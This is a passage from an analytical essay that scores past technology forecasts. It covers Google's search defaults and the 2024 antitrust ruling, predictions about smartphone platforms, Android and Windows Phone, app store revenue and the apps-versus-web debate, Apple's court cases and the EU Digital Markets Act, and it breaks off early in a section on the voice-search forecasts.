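Google's standard answer to its critics was that competition was "one click away". *The 2012 FTC staff papers* (Lipscomb, 2021), Google's response to the leak, points out that the FTC's lawyers had called the argument "compelling". The economists went further, writing that changing the default search engine on a phone took "a few taps" and that "these are trivial switching costs".

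The argument can be tested, because if switching is trivial, being the default is worth little and nobody should pay much for it. Heyer saw this and suggested finding out how much Google paid, but the released papers don't show that anybody checked. A lawsuit later revealed that Google paid Apple $1 billion in 2014. By 2021 Google was paying phone makers, carriers and browser companies more than $26 billion a year. Chris Barton, a Google manager, had explained the reason for exclusive deals with carriers: "otherwise Bing or Yahoo can come and steal away our Android search distribution".

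Manne and Auer instead see the payments as ordinary bids for valuable advertising space, and say the money can make phones cheaper. Apple also told regulators that it chose Google in many countries because Google was the best. Both points may be true, but neither explains why Google would pay billions to be the default if users could switch with no effort.

Defaults seem to matter most when another good search engine is available. After a complaint by Yandex, a Russian search company, Android phones in Russia began asking users to choose a search engine. Yandex already had more than 30% of the market, and it eventually overtook Google. A similar screen in the European Union made almost no difference, since Google's nearest rival there had less than 4%. A remedy that might have helped Bing in 2012 could therefore have been too late a few years later.

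A market can become concentrated even when switching is free, because most users can move to a slightly better engine and their searches then help it keep its lead.

### The 2024 ruling

The US Department of Justice sued Google in October 2020 over the same kind of default contracts. On 5 August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta held that Google had illegally monopolised general search and the text adverts that appear with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024), Google broke the law through its exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and carriers. Mehta wrote that Google "is a monopolist" and had "acted as one to maintain its monopoly", as quoted by PPC Land. He ruled on remedies in 2025.

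The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) puts Google's share of US searches at 80% in 2009 and 89.2% in 2020, when Bing had about 6%. On mobile devices, which the FTC's economists had thought too minor to matter, Google had 94.9%. The economists were probably wrong about Google's starting share as well as how it would change, and the comScore data they relied on may have been inaccurate. They gave Microsoft and Yahoo a steady 30% between them, but if Google had 80% in 2009, all its rivals together had at most 20%.

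Mehta left specialised sites and social networks out of the market for general search because people do not use them as substitutes. But he found that Google did not have monopoly power over search advertising as a whole, which includes the adverts Amazon sells beside its product listings.

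## Smartphones, 2007 to 2015: forecasts of who would win

By 2012, two newcomers, Apple and Google, had taken over the smartphone market. When Apple announced the iPhone in January 2007, most smartphones ran Symbian, the operating system used by Nokia, the world's largest phone maker. Research In Motion, which made the BlackBerry, and Microsoft, which made Windows Mobile, sold mainly to business users. Phones running Google's Android went on sale in October 2008.

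### First reactions to the iPhone

In December 2006, before Apple had announced a phone, Ed Colligan, the head of the smartphone maker Palm, argued that a newcomer would struggle to make a decent phone because Palm itself had struggled for years. People usually quote him as saying that "PC guys" would not "just walk in". Gruber (2022), who had helped to spread that version, reports that the journalist Dieter Bohn later obtained a recording in which Colligan said "The PC guys are not going to just, you know, knock this out". Colligan also said that rivals were welcome to try, which the popular version leaves out.

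In February 2007, Jim Balsillie, co-head of Research In Motion, called the iPhone "one more entrant into an already very busy space" (Fortune, 2017). He thought it an exaggeration to speak of a sea change for BlackBerry. He and Colligan both argued that it was hard to compete in the existing market, and neither considered that the iPhone might attract people who had never wanted a smartphone. An investment analyst in the same Fortune collection, however, recommended Apple's shares, arguing that a phone combined with a music player would appeal to more than ordinary phone buyers.

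According to MacRumors (2016), Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the iPhone, at $500 with a contract, was the most expensive phone in the world and that without a keyboard it would be a poor email machine for business customers. In late April 2007 he said it had "no chance" of winning a significant market share. In the longer quotation in Fortune (2008), he explained that Apple might make a lot of money, but that he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60%, 70% or 80% of the 1.3 billion phones sold than have the 2% or 3% that Apple might get.

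Ballmer gave no date for his forecast that Apple would get 2% or 3% of the mobile phone market. Gartner (2014) put Apple's share of all mobile phones, smart or not, at 7.5% in 2012, two and a half times the top of his range. By 2014 it was 10.2%. He was right that Apple would make money. He was also close to right that the way to win the most users was to put one company's software in other companies' phones, but that company was Google, not Microsoft. In 2014, Android was on about 53% of all phones sold and Microsoft's software was on about 2%, the low end of the share he had forecast for Apple (Gartner, 2015). In 2016 Ballmer said that he had missed Apple's idea of spreading the price over customers' monthly phone bills.

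### Christensen's theory of disruption

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, based his forecast on the distinction between sustaining and disruptive innovations in his book *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). A sustaining innovation is a better product for customers the leading firms already serve, so those firms have a strong incentive to match it and usually win. A disruptive innovation is at first simpler or cheaper and appeals to customers the leaders neglect. The leaders keep improving their products beyond what most people need, while the newcomer's product improves until it is good enough to take the leaders' main customers.

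Digitopoly's *Clay Christensen on the iPhone* (2012) quotes Christensen's June 2007 interview with BusinessWeek. He called the iPhone "a sustaining technology relative to Nokia" and said his theory of disruptive innovation predicted that Apple would not succeed with it, because the existing firms were "heavily motivated to beat" it. He applied the theory consistently, since the iPhone did more than its rivals and cost more. Nokia and Research In Motion did want to beat it, but they lost. In the same interview, which Schnell (2007) reproduces, Christensen found it hard to see what would disrupt Google, a forecast that has held up better.

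Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Apple and the crisis of disruption*, lists two more of Christensen's forecasts about Apple. In 2006 Christensen predicted the end of the iPod, Apple's music player, and in 2012 he expected Apple's phones to lose to the modular approach of Google and Samsung, in which different firms supply the software and the hardware. Elmer-DeWitt counts both as wrong, which is a little harsh. Phones did replace the iPod, though the iPhone was one of them. Apple's share of smartphone sales did fall, from 19.1% in 2012 to 15.9% in 2015, but its sales rose from 130 million phones to 226 million.

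Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*, by the analyst Ben Thompson, attributes the wrong forecasts to a difference between corporate and individual buyers. A company's purchasing department compares features and prices, and eventually stops paying for improvements. People who buy their own phones also care about how pleasant they are to use, and may always value improvements in that.

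*The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (King, 2017) reports that Christensen later called the iPhone disruptive after all, but to PCs rather than to other phones. That may well be true, but almost any success can be made to fit the theory if the forecaster can choose the threatened industry afterwards. The theory fits Android better, because Android phone makers sold cheap phones to people who had never owned a smartphone, while Nokia and BlackBerry still had better-off customers to protect.

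### Testing the theory on its own cases

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, King and Baatartogtokh (2015) asked roughly 80 industry experts whether each of the 77 examples in Christensen's first two books on disruptive innovation had the theory's four elements. The table gives the results as King later summarised them.

| Element of the theory | Cases that lacked it |
|---|---|
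| Leading firms were steadily improving their products | About 30% |
| The improvement went beyond what customers needed | Nearly 80% |
| Leading firms were able to respond but failed to | Almost 40% |
| Leading firms floundered as a result | Almost 40% |

Seven cases, or 9%, had all four elements, only slightly more than the about four or five expected if the elements had been distributed at random.

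The procedure favoured the theory. Christensen had picked the cases himself, and if two experts disagreed about one, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that agreed with him. But the experts were judging events long past, and "floundered" is a loose word, which the interviewers explained as losing significant market share. According to Ivey Publishing, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere and Martin Bienenstock disputed the conclusions. Because the study looked only at cases that Christensen had offered as examples of disruption, it can't show how often firms met the theory's conditions and survived, which a forecaster would need to know.

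Thomas Thurston got a much better result when he used the theory to predict whether new businesses would succeed. Asymco's *Misdiagnosing Failure* (2010) quotes a report that his model was wrong only 15% of the time and that the iPhone was one of its errors. How good that is depends on how many of the businesses failed. If 80% did, a forecaster who always predicted failure would have been wrong 20% of the time. Predicting that a new product will fail is usually right, but it would have been wrong about the iPhone.

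### The analysts' numbers for Android

Analyst firms took the newcomers more seriously than the phone makers did, but still greatly underestimated them. In October 2009 Gartner forecast that Android would rise from 1.6% of sales in early 2009 to 14.5% in 2012, while Symbian would fall from 49.3% to 39% and stay in first place (The Register, *Android to overtake iPhone in 2012*). Soon afterwards Gartner raised its forecast for Android to 18% and cut its forecast for Windows Mobile by 17 million phones, after Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had criticised the product (IT World Canada, *Symbian, Android to lead smart phone OS race in ’12*).

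In September 2010, Gartner and IDC both published forecasts for 2014 (Gartner, 2010; Nagel, 2010, *IDC*). In April 2011, Gartner expected Android's share of the global smartphone OS market to reach 49.2% in 2012 and then stop growing, with 48.8% in 2015 (domain-b, 2011, *Android gain 49 % global smartphone OS market by end 2012*). A few days earlier, IDC had forecast a 45.4% share for Android in 2015.

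The table compares the forecasts for Android with later counts, using the same share error (in percentage points) and skill score as before. One column of skill scores assumes that Android stayed at 1.6%, its share in early 2009. The other assumes that it stayed at its share when the analysts made the forecast, which is the fairer test.

| Forecast | Target year | Forecast share | Actual share | Share error | Skill against 1.6% | Skill against share at the time |
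|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2009 | 2012 | 14.5% | 66.4% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gartner, October 2009, revised | 2012 | 18% | 66.4% | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| IDC, September 2010 | 2014 | 24.6% | 81.5% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Gartner, September 2010 | 2014 | 29.6% | 80.7% | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| IDC, March 2011 | 2015 | 45.4% | 81.6% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Gartner, April 2011 | 2012 | 49.2% | 66.4% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
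| Gartner, April 2011 | 2015 | 48.8% | 81.6% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The outcomes are Gartner's counts, except that IDC's forecast for 2014 is compared with IDC's own count, in Display Daily. The share for 2015 comes from Gartner (2017). The table treats the October 2009 forecast as one for all of 2012 because it assumed sales of 522 million phones, which is a year's total, though some reports said it was for the fourth quarter.

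Every forecast was more accurate than assuming that market shares would stay the same. Predicting in October 2009 that Android would multiply its 1.6% market share by eleven took some courage, although the share actually grew about 41-fold. The September 2010 forecasts are less impressive. Gartner admitted that Android was about to take second place almost two years earlier than it had predicted the year before, yet it again forecast that Android's growth would slow at once. By Gartner's own estimate, Android had gained 13.8 points in a year, but Gartner expected it to gain only 11.9 more in the next four. Continued growth of 13.8 points a year would have given Android 72.9% in 2014, an error of 8 points, compared with 51 for Gartner's forecast.

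Extending the trend doesn't always work, since it would have produced an absurd figure for online sales in 2003. But Gartner's forecast already looked doubtful when it came out. Android had 25.5% of sales that quarter by Gartner's own count (Android Community, 2010), more than IDC expected it to have in 2014.

The errors are larger still for the incumbents. This is how the two firms' September 2010 forecasts for 2014 turned out.

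| System | Gartner's estimate for 2010 | Gartner's forecast for 2014 | IDC's forecast for 2014 | Gartner's count for 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian | 40.1% | 30.2% | 32.9% | 0.5% at most |
| Android | 17.7% | 29.6% | 24.6% | 80.7% |
| BlackBerry | 17.5% | 11.7% | 17.3% | 0.6% |
| Apple's iOS | 15.4% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 15.4% |
| Windows | 4.7% | 3.9% | 9.8% | 2.8% |

Both firms expected the old leaders to decline slowly. Gartner's forecast of Apple's market share was very accurate, although a forecast of no change would have been exactly right. Gartner still underestimated Apple's sales by a third because the whole market grew much faster than it expected. It forecast sales of 876 million smartphones in 2014, but people bought 1,245 million.

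Informa, a British research company, did better on timing. *Analyst* (Weintraub, 2010) reports that Informa forecast in March 2009 that Android would outsell the iPhone by 2012, and in September 2010 that it would outsell Symbian in 2012. Android passed the iPhone in 2010. It passed Symbian in the last quarter of that year, according to figures from the research firm Canalys in The Christian Science Monitor's *Android now world's most popular phone OS*. Informa was therefore up to two years late on both. Gartner still had Symbian slightly ahead in 2014, so it was at least four years late, and Android passed Symbian within four months of Gartner publishing its forecast. Informa also expected half a billion Android phones in use by 2015. Phone makers sold more than that in the fifteen months to December 2012.

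### Windows Phone

In September 2010 Gartner forecast that Windows would have 3.9% of the market in 2014, close to the 2.8% it got. In February 2011 Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian with Microsoft's new system, Windows Phone. Gartner raised its forecast to 19.5% for 2015, "solely by virtue of Microsoft's alliance with Nokia". IDC forecast 20.9%, according to MSPoweruser's *IDC Expects Windows Phone To Be No.2 Smartphone OS By 2015*. Pyramid Research went furthest, predicting that Windows Phone would lead the market as early as 2013 (*Why Windows Phone Will Beat Android, Pyramid Finds*, 2011).

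Microsoft's smartphone share was 3.2% in 2013. By the third quarter of 2015 it was 1.7%, according to Gartner (2015), which by then expected it to stay small because consumers preferred competing systems. Gartner's 2011 forecast was about 18 points too high, while an assumption that Microsoft would keep its 2010 share of 4.2% was 2.5 points too high. Measured against that assumption, the forecast's skill score is about −6.

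The alliance mattered because Nokia was still the biggest phone maker, but the analysts seem to have assumed that Nokia's customers would follow it to Microsoft. Gartner's 2015 forecast for Windows was about half of Symbian's share in 2010. *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) quotes IDC's June 2011 forecast of more than 20%, "assuming that Nokia's transition to Windows Phone goes smoothly". Nobody defined a smooth transition, so IDC could blame any error on that condition. The mistake about Windows also explains much of the mistake about Android, because Gartner gave Windows and BlackBerry most of the 2015 share that it wrongly withheld from Android.

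### Why Android grew so fast

Google gave Android to phone makers free, as *Android smartphone share to rise, prices to fall* (2011) notes, and could afford to because it earned its money from advertising. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said that with a billion users Google would need only about $10 a year from each. Samsung, LG, Motorola and HTC could all sell Android phones at once, at every price, while Apple was a single company that preferred high margins. In AppleInsider's *Multi-phone Android platform seen overtaking iPhone by 2012*, Gartner's Ken Dulaney gave this as his reason for expecting Android to overtake the iPhone. He was right about the reason but badly underestimated how much it would help Android.

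An Informa analyst predicted in 2010 that if Nokia adopted Android, Android would gain a monopoly like that of Windows on PCs. Anssi Vanjoki, a Nokia executive who was about to leave, compared adopting it to boys wetting their trousers to keep warm. Nokia did not adopt Android, which still reached about 80% of the smartphone market.

Apps gave smartphone platforms the kind of network effect that had protected Windows. In 2010 an IDC analyst quoted by PocketGamer.biz listed the growing app store among the reasons for Android's popularity, but IDC gave the network effect little weight in its forecast.

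People also replaced phones quickly. *The pros weigh in* (Weintraub, 2010) argued that IDC and Gartner were both too cautious about Android, partly because many Americans on two-year contracts had not had a chance to buy a new phone since Android appeared. If a new system wins 70% of sales from launch and people replace half of all phones each year, it will be on 61% of the phones in use after three years. If they replace a fifth each year, as they might with PCs, it will be on only 34%. Even Weintraub expected Android to pass Symbian by the end of 2012, about two years later than it did.

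Market growth mattered at least as much as replacement. Nokia and its partners sold 81 million Symbian phones in 2009, and people worldwide bought 680 million smartphones in 2012. If every 2009 Symbian customer had bought another Symbian phone in 2012, Symbian would have had only 12% of sales. For Gartner's forecast of 39% to be right, Nokia also had to win over a large part of the new buyers. Symbian's share in the last quarter of 2012 was 1.2%, according to Gartner (2013).

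### One concentrated market and one crowded one

The forecasts also underestimated how concentrated the market would become. Gartner expected it to "consolidate around a few key OS providers", by which it meant about four, and forecast that its top two would have a combined share of 59.8% in 2014. The actual top two, Android and iOS, had 96.1%. A common measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, is 10,000 for a monopoly. It was about 6,800 in 2014, compared with about 2,200 in Gartner's forecast. Engadget (2013) reported that the research firm Strategy Analytics was already calling the market a duopoly at the end of 2012.

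The market for the phones themselves was much less concentrated. Samsung had 24.7% of smartphone sales in 2014, Apple 15.4% and nobody else more than 7%, which gives an index of about 1,000. Google's free software made it easier for small Chinese manufacturers to sell phones, and each phone they sold strengthened Google's position. In 2009, someone could have predicted that smartphones would end up with a few large firms, or with many, and been right about one of the two markets.

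### What the experts got right

In 2008 the Pew Internet Project and Elon University asked 1,196 people, 578 of them leading internet experts, about scenarios for 2020. According to Elon University (2008), 77% of the experts agreed that a mobile device would be the main way most of the world went online. That would be a large change, since at most 15% of the about 4 billion mobile phones at the time could use the internet, based on figures in MediaPost's *Pew* (2008). Smartphones outsold simpler phones for the first time in 2013, and by 2020 phones were the most common way of getting online.

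The survey tested forecasts only loosely. Chief Marketer's *Mobile the Key to Internet in 2020* explains that respondents read a paragraph written for them and chose "mostly agree" or "mostly disagree". The mobile paragraph, printed in Pew Research Center's *Scenario 1* (2008), also predicted that phone companies would accept universal standards and that the phone would be the only internet connection for most of the world's people. That last prediction was much harder to satisfy, since a large minority of people were still offline in 2020. Respondents who agreed with the main idea but doubted the rest could not show this with a tick. But they did not agree with every scenario. CircleID's *Experts Predict Mobile as Main Online Access by 2020* reports that 60% rejected one in which governments and companies controlled copying effectively.

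Morgan Stanley's analysts also expected mobile use of the internet to overtake desktop use, and by May 2015 more Google searches in the United States came from mobile devices than from computers. These forecasts were easier than Gartner's in one respect, because they depended only on capable phones getting cheaper, whoever made them. Market shares in 2012 depended on what Google charged for its software and on decisions Nokia had not yet made.

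In the same survey, 64% favoured a scenario in which people would control devices in 2020 by touch, speech and typing. Phones sold in 2020 offered all three. The scenario did not require people to use speech as much as touch or typing.

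## App stores, 2007 to today: apps against the open web, and the store as gatekeeper

Apps helped the iPhone and Android shut out other phone systems, but Apple did not at first intend to let other companies write them for the iPhone. On 11 June 2007, less than three weeks before the phone went on sale, Apple told developers to build web apps, which run inside the phone's browser. In its press release, *iPhone to Support Third-Party Web 2.0 Applications* (2007), chief executive Steve Jobs promised that people would be surprised at how well these programs looked and worked. Apple argued that web apps could add features to the phone without making it less secure.

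Many developers wanted native apps, which run directly on the phone's operating system and can use more of its hardware. Some wrote them without permission, and an Apple software update wiped them out. According to Cult of Mac, Jobs was the main opponent within Apple of an app store, but he changed his mind after the executive Phil Schiller and the board member Art Levinson lobbied him. In October 2007 Jobs announced that Apple would release tools for native apps. In his letter, reprinted in *Steve Jobs* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2007), he looked forward to "hundreds of new applications". The store opened on 11 July 2008 and had more than 3,000 apps two months later, according to Apple's *App Store Downloads Top 100 Million Worldwide* (2008).

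Apple corrected its mistake within four months, but the web-app plan it dropped would have given it much less power. Developers could have kept their programs on their own servers, changed them at will and charged customers directly. In March 2008, Jobs announced that the store would be the "exclusive way to distribute iPhone applications" (Fortt, 2008, *Live blog*) and that Apple would keep 30% of the revenue from each app.

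### Forecasts of what apps would earn

Apple presented the store as a service that would roughly pay for itself. "We don't intend to make any money off the App Store," Jobs said that March. In June, two investment analysts disagreed about how much it would sell (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008, *Will the App Store be a cash cow for Apple?*). Toni Sacconaghi of Bernstein Research forecast at most $150 million by the end of 2009, while Gene Munster of Piper Jaffray forecast $780 million in 2009 alone. Both assumed that the average device owner would buy two apps at $5 each. They differed mainly over the number of owners. Sacconaghi estimated 25 million, and Munster, who included iPod touch owners, estimated 78 million.

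Customers spent $30 million in the App Store's first month (Elmer-DeWitt, *Steve Jobs*, 2008). At that pace, sales would pass Sacconaghi's limit in December 2008, a year early. Jobs now said in an interview that apps might "at some point" become a billion-dollar market, and admitted that Apple had not expected the store to be so big (9to5Mac, *Even Steve Jobs didn’t realize how big the App Store would be*, 2018). By June 2010 Apple had paid developers $1 billion (The Next Web, *Apple Has Paid One Billion Dollars To App Developers*, 2010), which implies total sales of about $1.4 billion. That is roughly $750 million a year, so Munster's forecast was probably close.

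Analyst firms then made forecasts for all app stores together. MediaPost's *Consumers To Spend $6.2B On Mobile Apps This Year* (2010) gives Gartner's forecasts for 2013, and Eddy's *Mobile App Downloads to Hit 102 Billion in 2013* (2013) gives the firm's estimates from late that year. App Annie, which tracks app sales, forecast consumer spending for 2020, and PocketGamer.biz's *Mobile consumers spent $143 billion on apps in 2020* (2021) reports App Annie's later count.

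| Forecast | Target | Forecast value | Later estimate | Ratio of forecast to estimate | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, December 2009 | Revenue in 2013 | $29.5bn | $26bn | 1.13 | 0.84 |
| Gartner, December 2009 | Downloads in 2013 | 21.6bn | 102bn | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| App Annie, February 2016 | Spending in 2020 | $101bn | $143bn | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Gartner's revenue forecast was right because two large errors cancelled out. People downloaded almost five times as many apps as Gartner expected, and each download brought in about 25 cents instead of $1.36. Gartner also seems to have misjudged the market it started from. It put 2009 revenue at $4.2 billion, about three times what Apple's store had taken in during its first 23 months, although by Gartner's account Apple supplied nearly nine in ten downloads in 2010.

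The firm's next forecast, in a January 2011 release that carefully defined what it counted, was for revenue of $58 billion in 2014. By Gartner's own 2013 estimate, revenue would have had to more than double in one year to reach that figure. Gartner also overcorrected on downloads. In January 2014 it forecast 268 billion for 2017 (Gartner 2014), but App Annie counted only 218 billion in 2020.

App Annie's forecast for 2020 was too low, and the pandemic does not explain the error, because spending had already passed the forecast in 2019. Spending grew by 20% in 2020, so it must have been about $119 billion the year before. The forecast and the actual total are fairly comparable, since both cover Apple's store, Google's and other Android stores. According to MarketingProfs, the forecast left out advertising and online shopping, so it covered only part of what companies earned through apps.

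### "The Web Is Dead"

In 2010 Wired magazine ran a cover story called "The Web Is Dead", in which Chris Anderson, who had made the Long Tail forecast, and Michael Wolff argued that people were leaving the open web for closed services that worked better. They saw this as a regular cycle in which a technology spreads freely until somebody finds a way to own it. Despite the title, they expected the non-commercial web to go on thriving and doubted only that the web would be the main marketplace for digital goods, though they gave no date for their forecast.

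Between August and October 2011, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 1,021 people to choose between two statements about 2020. In the first, most people did most of their work, play, communication and creation on the open web, and apps were useful for a limited number of purposes. In the second, most people preferred apps for most of these activities, and the web seemed less important than before. Pew's *The Future of Apps and Web*, published in March 2012, reports that 59% chose the web statement and 35% chose the app statement.

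The majority was weaker than it looks. The organisers invited people who had made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s, participants in their earlier surveys, and others with a stake in the internet, and encouraged them all to pass the invitation on. People who had cared about the internet for that long probably valued its openness more than the average phone owner did. Some admitted voting for what they hoped would happen. Pew Research Center reported that Janna Anderson, who co-wrote the study, thought the true result was "probably closer to a 50-50 outcome".

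Supporters of the web relied heavily on HTML5, a new version of the language of web pages that would let them work much like apps. Rob Scott, Nokia's chief technology officer, expected web apps to begin replacing native ones once phones had capable browsers. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said it could go either way but he would bet on HTML5 making the web very attractive. Others thought companies would tire of paying store owners. In Elon University's *The 2012 Survey* (2012), Mike Liebhold of the Institute for the Future predicted that large content providers would increasingly offer their services directly on the web, and Christian Huitema of Microsoft saw companies already avoiding the stores. These arguments were reasonable, but three of the four forecasters worked for companies with a reason to favor the web, since Nokia and Microsoft were losing the contest for apps and Google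 earned most of its money from web searches.

Those who predicted that apps would beat the open web thought convenience would win. Several disliked that outcome, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for their answers. The law professor Susan Crawford compared apps to closed, cleaned-up cable channels and expected large companies to push people towards them. Seth Finkelstein, a programmer, thought the open web might survive mainly as a romantic symbol. The consultant Stowe Boyd made the boldest forecast with a date, that the browser would go from the most used tool to the least used within five to seven years.

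### Scoring the survey

Like the 2008 scenario about mobile phones, each statement combined several claims and had no resolution criterion. The simplest test is to compare time spent in apps with time spent on the web. In June 2011, two months before the survey opened, researchers reported that time spent in apps had risen 91% in a year and overtaken time on the web. Anyone who assumed that this trend would continue would have chosen apps.

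App Annie estimated smartphone use in 2020 at 4.2 hours a day. Industry estimates commonly put about nine-tenths of phone time in apps, which would be roughly 3.8 hours, with the other 0.4 hours in a browser. Someone who also spent more than about 3.4 hours a day in a computer browser, as many office workers did, would still have used the web more than apps. Most of the world's people did not work at a computer, and they clearly spent more time in apps.

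Even the count of hours depends on how apps and the web are defined. Mark Watson, an engineer at Netflix, pointed out in the survey that many apps already just displayed a web page in a window without the usual browser controls. A person who follows a link inside Facebook's app and reads a newspaper's website is using both an app and the web, but researchers who measure by app will count that time as Facebook use.

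The comparison between apps and the web comes out differently when measured by sales. American shoppers in 2020 still spent more online through computers than through phones, and on a computer they nearly always shop in a browser. In China, people did most of their online shopping on phones, largely inside apps. The result is different again when measured by earnings from software.

| Measure for 2020 | Better supported statement |
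|---|---|
| Time on phones | Apps |
| Time on all devices, office workers | Often the web |
| Online shopping in the United States | The web |
| Online shopping in China | Apps |
| Earnings from consumer games | Apps |
| Earnings from business software | The web |

People spent $143 billion through app stores, and developers would have received about $100 billion of that at a 70% share. The web has no comparable total, because websites take payments through many companies. Most of the app store spending went to games. Companies that sell software to other businesses mostly charge by subscription and deliver it through a browser, so the web was the better place for them to earn money.

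The 59% were wrong that people would use apps for only a limited range of purposes. By 2020 people used them to bank, find their way, talk to friends and watch films. Boyd and Scott were also wrong, because in 2018 the browser was still among the most used programs on phones and computers, and web apps had not displaced native ones on phones. The respondents who expected the two to merge were probably closest to right, but their forecast was the hardest to prove false.

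### Who earned the money

In March 2008 John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, predicted a "gold rush" for independent developers. In *From the DF Archive* (2021), he wrote that apps had become as important as he expected, but that he had not foreseen how free apps would distort the market for paid ones, and that small Mac developers had gained much less than he predicted.

App revenue was concentrated from the first month, when the makers of the ten best-selling apps earned about $9 million of the $21 million that went to developers. Sega said it had sold more than 300,000 copies of one $9.99 game in 20 days, which would have earned it about $2.1 million after Apple's share, a tenth of the $21 million. Games later brought in about 85% of app revenue worldwide, according to GamesBeat's *Mobile games hit $34.8B in 2015, taking 85% of all app revenues*. The judge in Epic Games'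 lawsuit against Apple found that games brought in about 70% of revenue on Apple's store, and that fewer than a tenth of customers accounted for that money.

The analyst firm Gartner eventually warned developers, predicting in January 2014 that through 2018 less than 0.01% of consumer apps would "be considered a financial success by their developers" (Gartner, 2014). In a store with a million apps, that would be fewer than 100. Gartner was right that success would be rare, but nobody could check the number, because success depended on what each developer had hoped to earn.

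### Why few people foresaw the gatekeeper

As with the Long Tail, sales can spread over many products and still pass through one company. Few forecasts made between 2008 and 2012 considered that company's power, partly because the 30% commission looked cheap. In a press release by Apple (2008), the developer Wayne Yurtin called a 70% share "the best deal out there in mobile". Paul Kafasis, whose company made Mac software, told Gruber that the split was "livable". Developers compared the commission with what phone companies had charged and with the cost of selling software themselves, and few asked what would happen if Apple never lowered it.

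Investors asked whether the store would noticeably raise Apple's profits, and for several years it did not. At the March 2008 event, the venture capitalist John Doerr, whose firm set up a $100 million fund for iPhone apps, said the fund should be enough to start "a dozen Amazons, or even four Googles". He expected the next giants to be app makers and had little reason, on Apple's stage, to discuss what they would owe Apple.

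In 2007 Jobs defended Apple's control over other companies' apps as protection against viruses. In August 2008 he confirmed that Apple could remotely remove a malicious app from people's phones, and said he hoped never to use this power. That same month Apple removed from its store I Am Rich, a $999.99 app that only displayed a picture of a ruby. A spokeswoman called the removal a "judgment call", and it showed that Apple could end a business on its own judgement.

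The largest change came when developers stopped charging for the app itself. Purchases made inside apps, such as extra lives in a game, brought in 11% of store revenue in 2012, and Gartner expected 48% by 2017. The store's commission, which had applied to the one-time price of an app, now applied to everything a customer later bought inside it. Suppose a music service charges $10 a month and pays $7 of it to record companies. A 30% commission takes the remaining $3, so the service must raise its price or stop selling subscriptions in the app. If Apple runs its own music service, it pays no commission. This was hard to imagine in 2008, when most people thought of apps as small programs costing a few dollars.

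Some respondents to the 2011 survey did see the problem. One wrote anonymously that companies like Apple ruled their stores "with iron fists" and that developers would turn to the web to stop a middleman from taking a share. Liebhold and Huitema had made the same argument. They were right about developers' resentment but wrong that developers could easily leave. iPhone owners could get native apps only from Apple's store. Apple also required every iPhone browser to use its own web engine, so it largely controlled how good web apps could be on the iPhone. For example, they could not send notifications until 2023.

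### The court cases and the European law

Epic Games, which makes the game Fortnite, tested that control in August 2020 by switching on a hidden feature that let players pay Epic directly at a lower price. Apple removed the game within hours, and Epic sued the same day, as Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, recounts. The ruling by the U.S. District Court (2021) depended largely on how to define the market, as Microsoft's case had. Epic defined the market as Apple's own operating system, where Apple had no rivals. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers defined it as mobile gaming transactions, which gave Apple a share of a little over 55%, and she decided most of the antitrust claims in Apple's favour.

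The judge still found that the 30% commission had led to "supracompetitive" prices, higher than competition would allow, according to TweakTown's *Apple's 30% App Store commission is 'supracompetitive,' court declares*. She also ruled that Apple had broken California law by barring developers from telling customers in their apps about cheaper ways to pay, and ordered it to stop.

Apple responded by allowing links to outside websites but charging 27% on purchases made within seven days of a customer following one. If card payments cost a developer 3%, the developer would pay $2.70 to Apple and $0.30 in card fees on a $10 purchase outside the store, the same $3 total that Apple charged inside it. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held that Apple had wilfully violated her order, as Pixel Envy's *U.S. Judge Rules Apple Is Not in Compliance With Injunction* describes.

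The appeals court sent the question of what commission Apple may charge on such purchases back to the trial court, and on 28 April 2026 it refused to delay those proceedings further (order included in Apple, 2026). In May, Apple asked the Supreme Court to review the contempt finding, arguing that a court should punish a company only for conduct its order had clearly forbidden (Apple, 2026).

Google fared worse than Apple against Epic, even though Android had always allowed other app stores. A jury found against Google in 2023, and in July 2025 the appeals court upheld an injunction meant to open its store to rivals. The court rejected Google's argument that Apple's victory prevented Epic from defining the market differently this time (ruling filed with the Supreme Court by Google, 2025). A 2020 forecast that the more open system would be safer in court would have been wrong.

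The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets numerical thresholds, which avoid most of the argument about markets. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other tests, its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The European Commission named Apple a gatekeeper in September 2023. From March 2024 Apple had to let people in the EU install apps from other stores and let developers direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for breaking the rule on directing customers to other offers. Apple changed its EU terms in June and appealed the fine in July, but the appeal did not suspend its duties under the law.

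## The interface after the smartphone: forecasts of voice, chatbots, the metaverse and AI search, 2014 to 2026

While Apple, Google and Epic fought over app stores, forecasters were already predicting what would replace apps and touchscreens. They expected people to talk to speakers, message chatbots, wear headsets and ask AI programs the questions they used to type into a search engine. Nearly all of these forecasts were for a specific year between 2019 and 2026.

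### Half of all searches by voice

The most repeated forecast of the period was that 50% of searches would be voice searches by 2020. Marketers usually credited it to the research company comScore, which never made that forecast.

The 50% figure came from Baidu, the largest search company in China. In September 2014 its chief executive, Robin Li, told the company's annual conference that voice and images would together exceed 50% of searches within five years (China Internet Watch, 2014). Baidu's chief scientist, Andrew Ng, gave the same estimate at a meetup in San Francisco that month, on the condition that progress continued at its current rate. About one in ten of Baidu's queries was spoken at the time (VentureBeat, 2014). To reach 50% from there in five years, the share would have to grow by about 38% a year.

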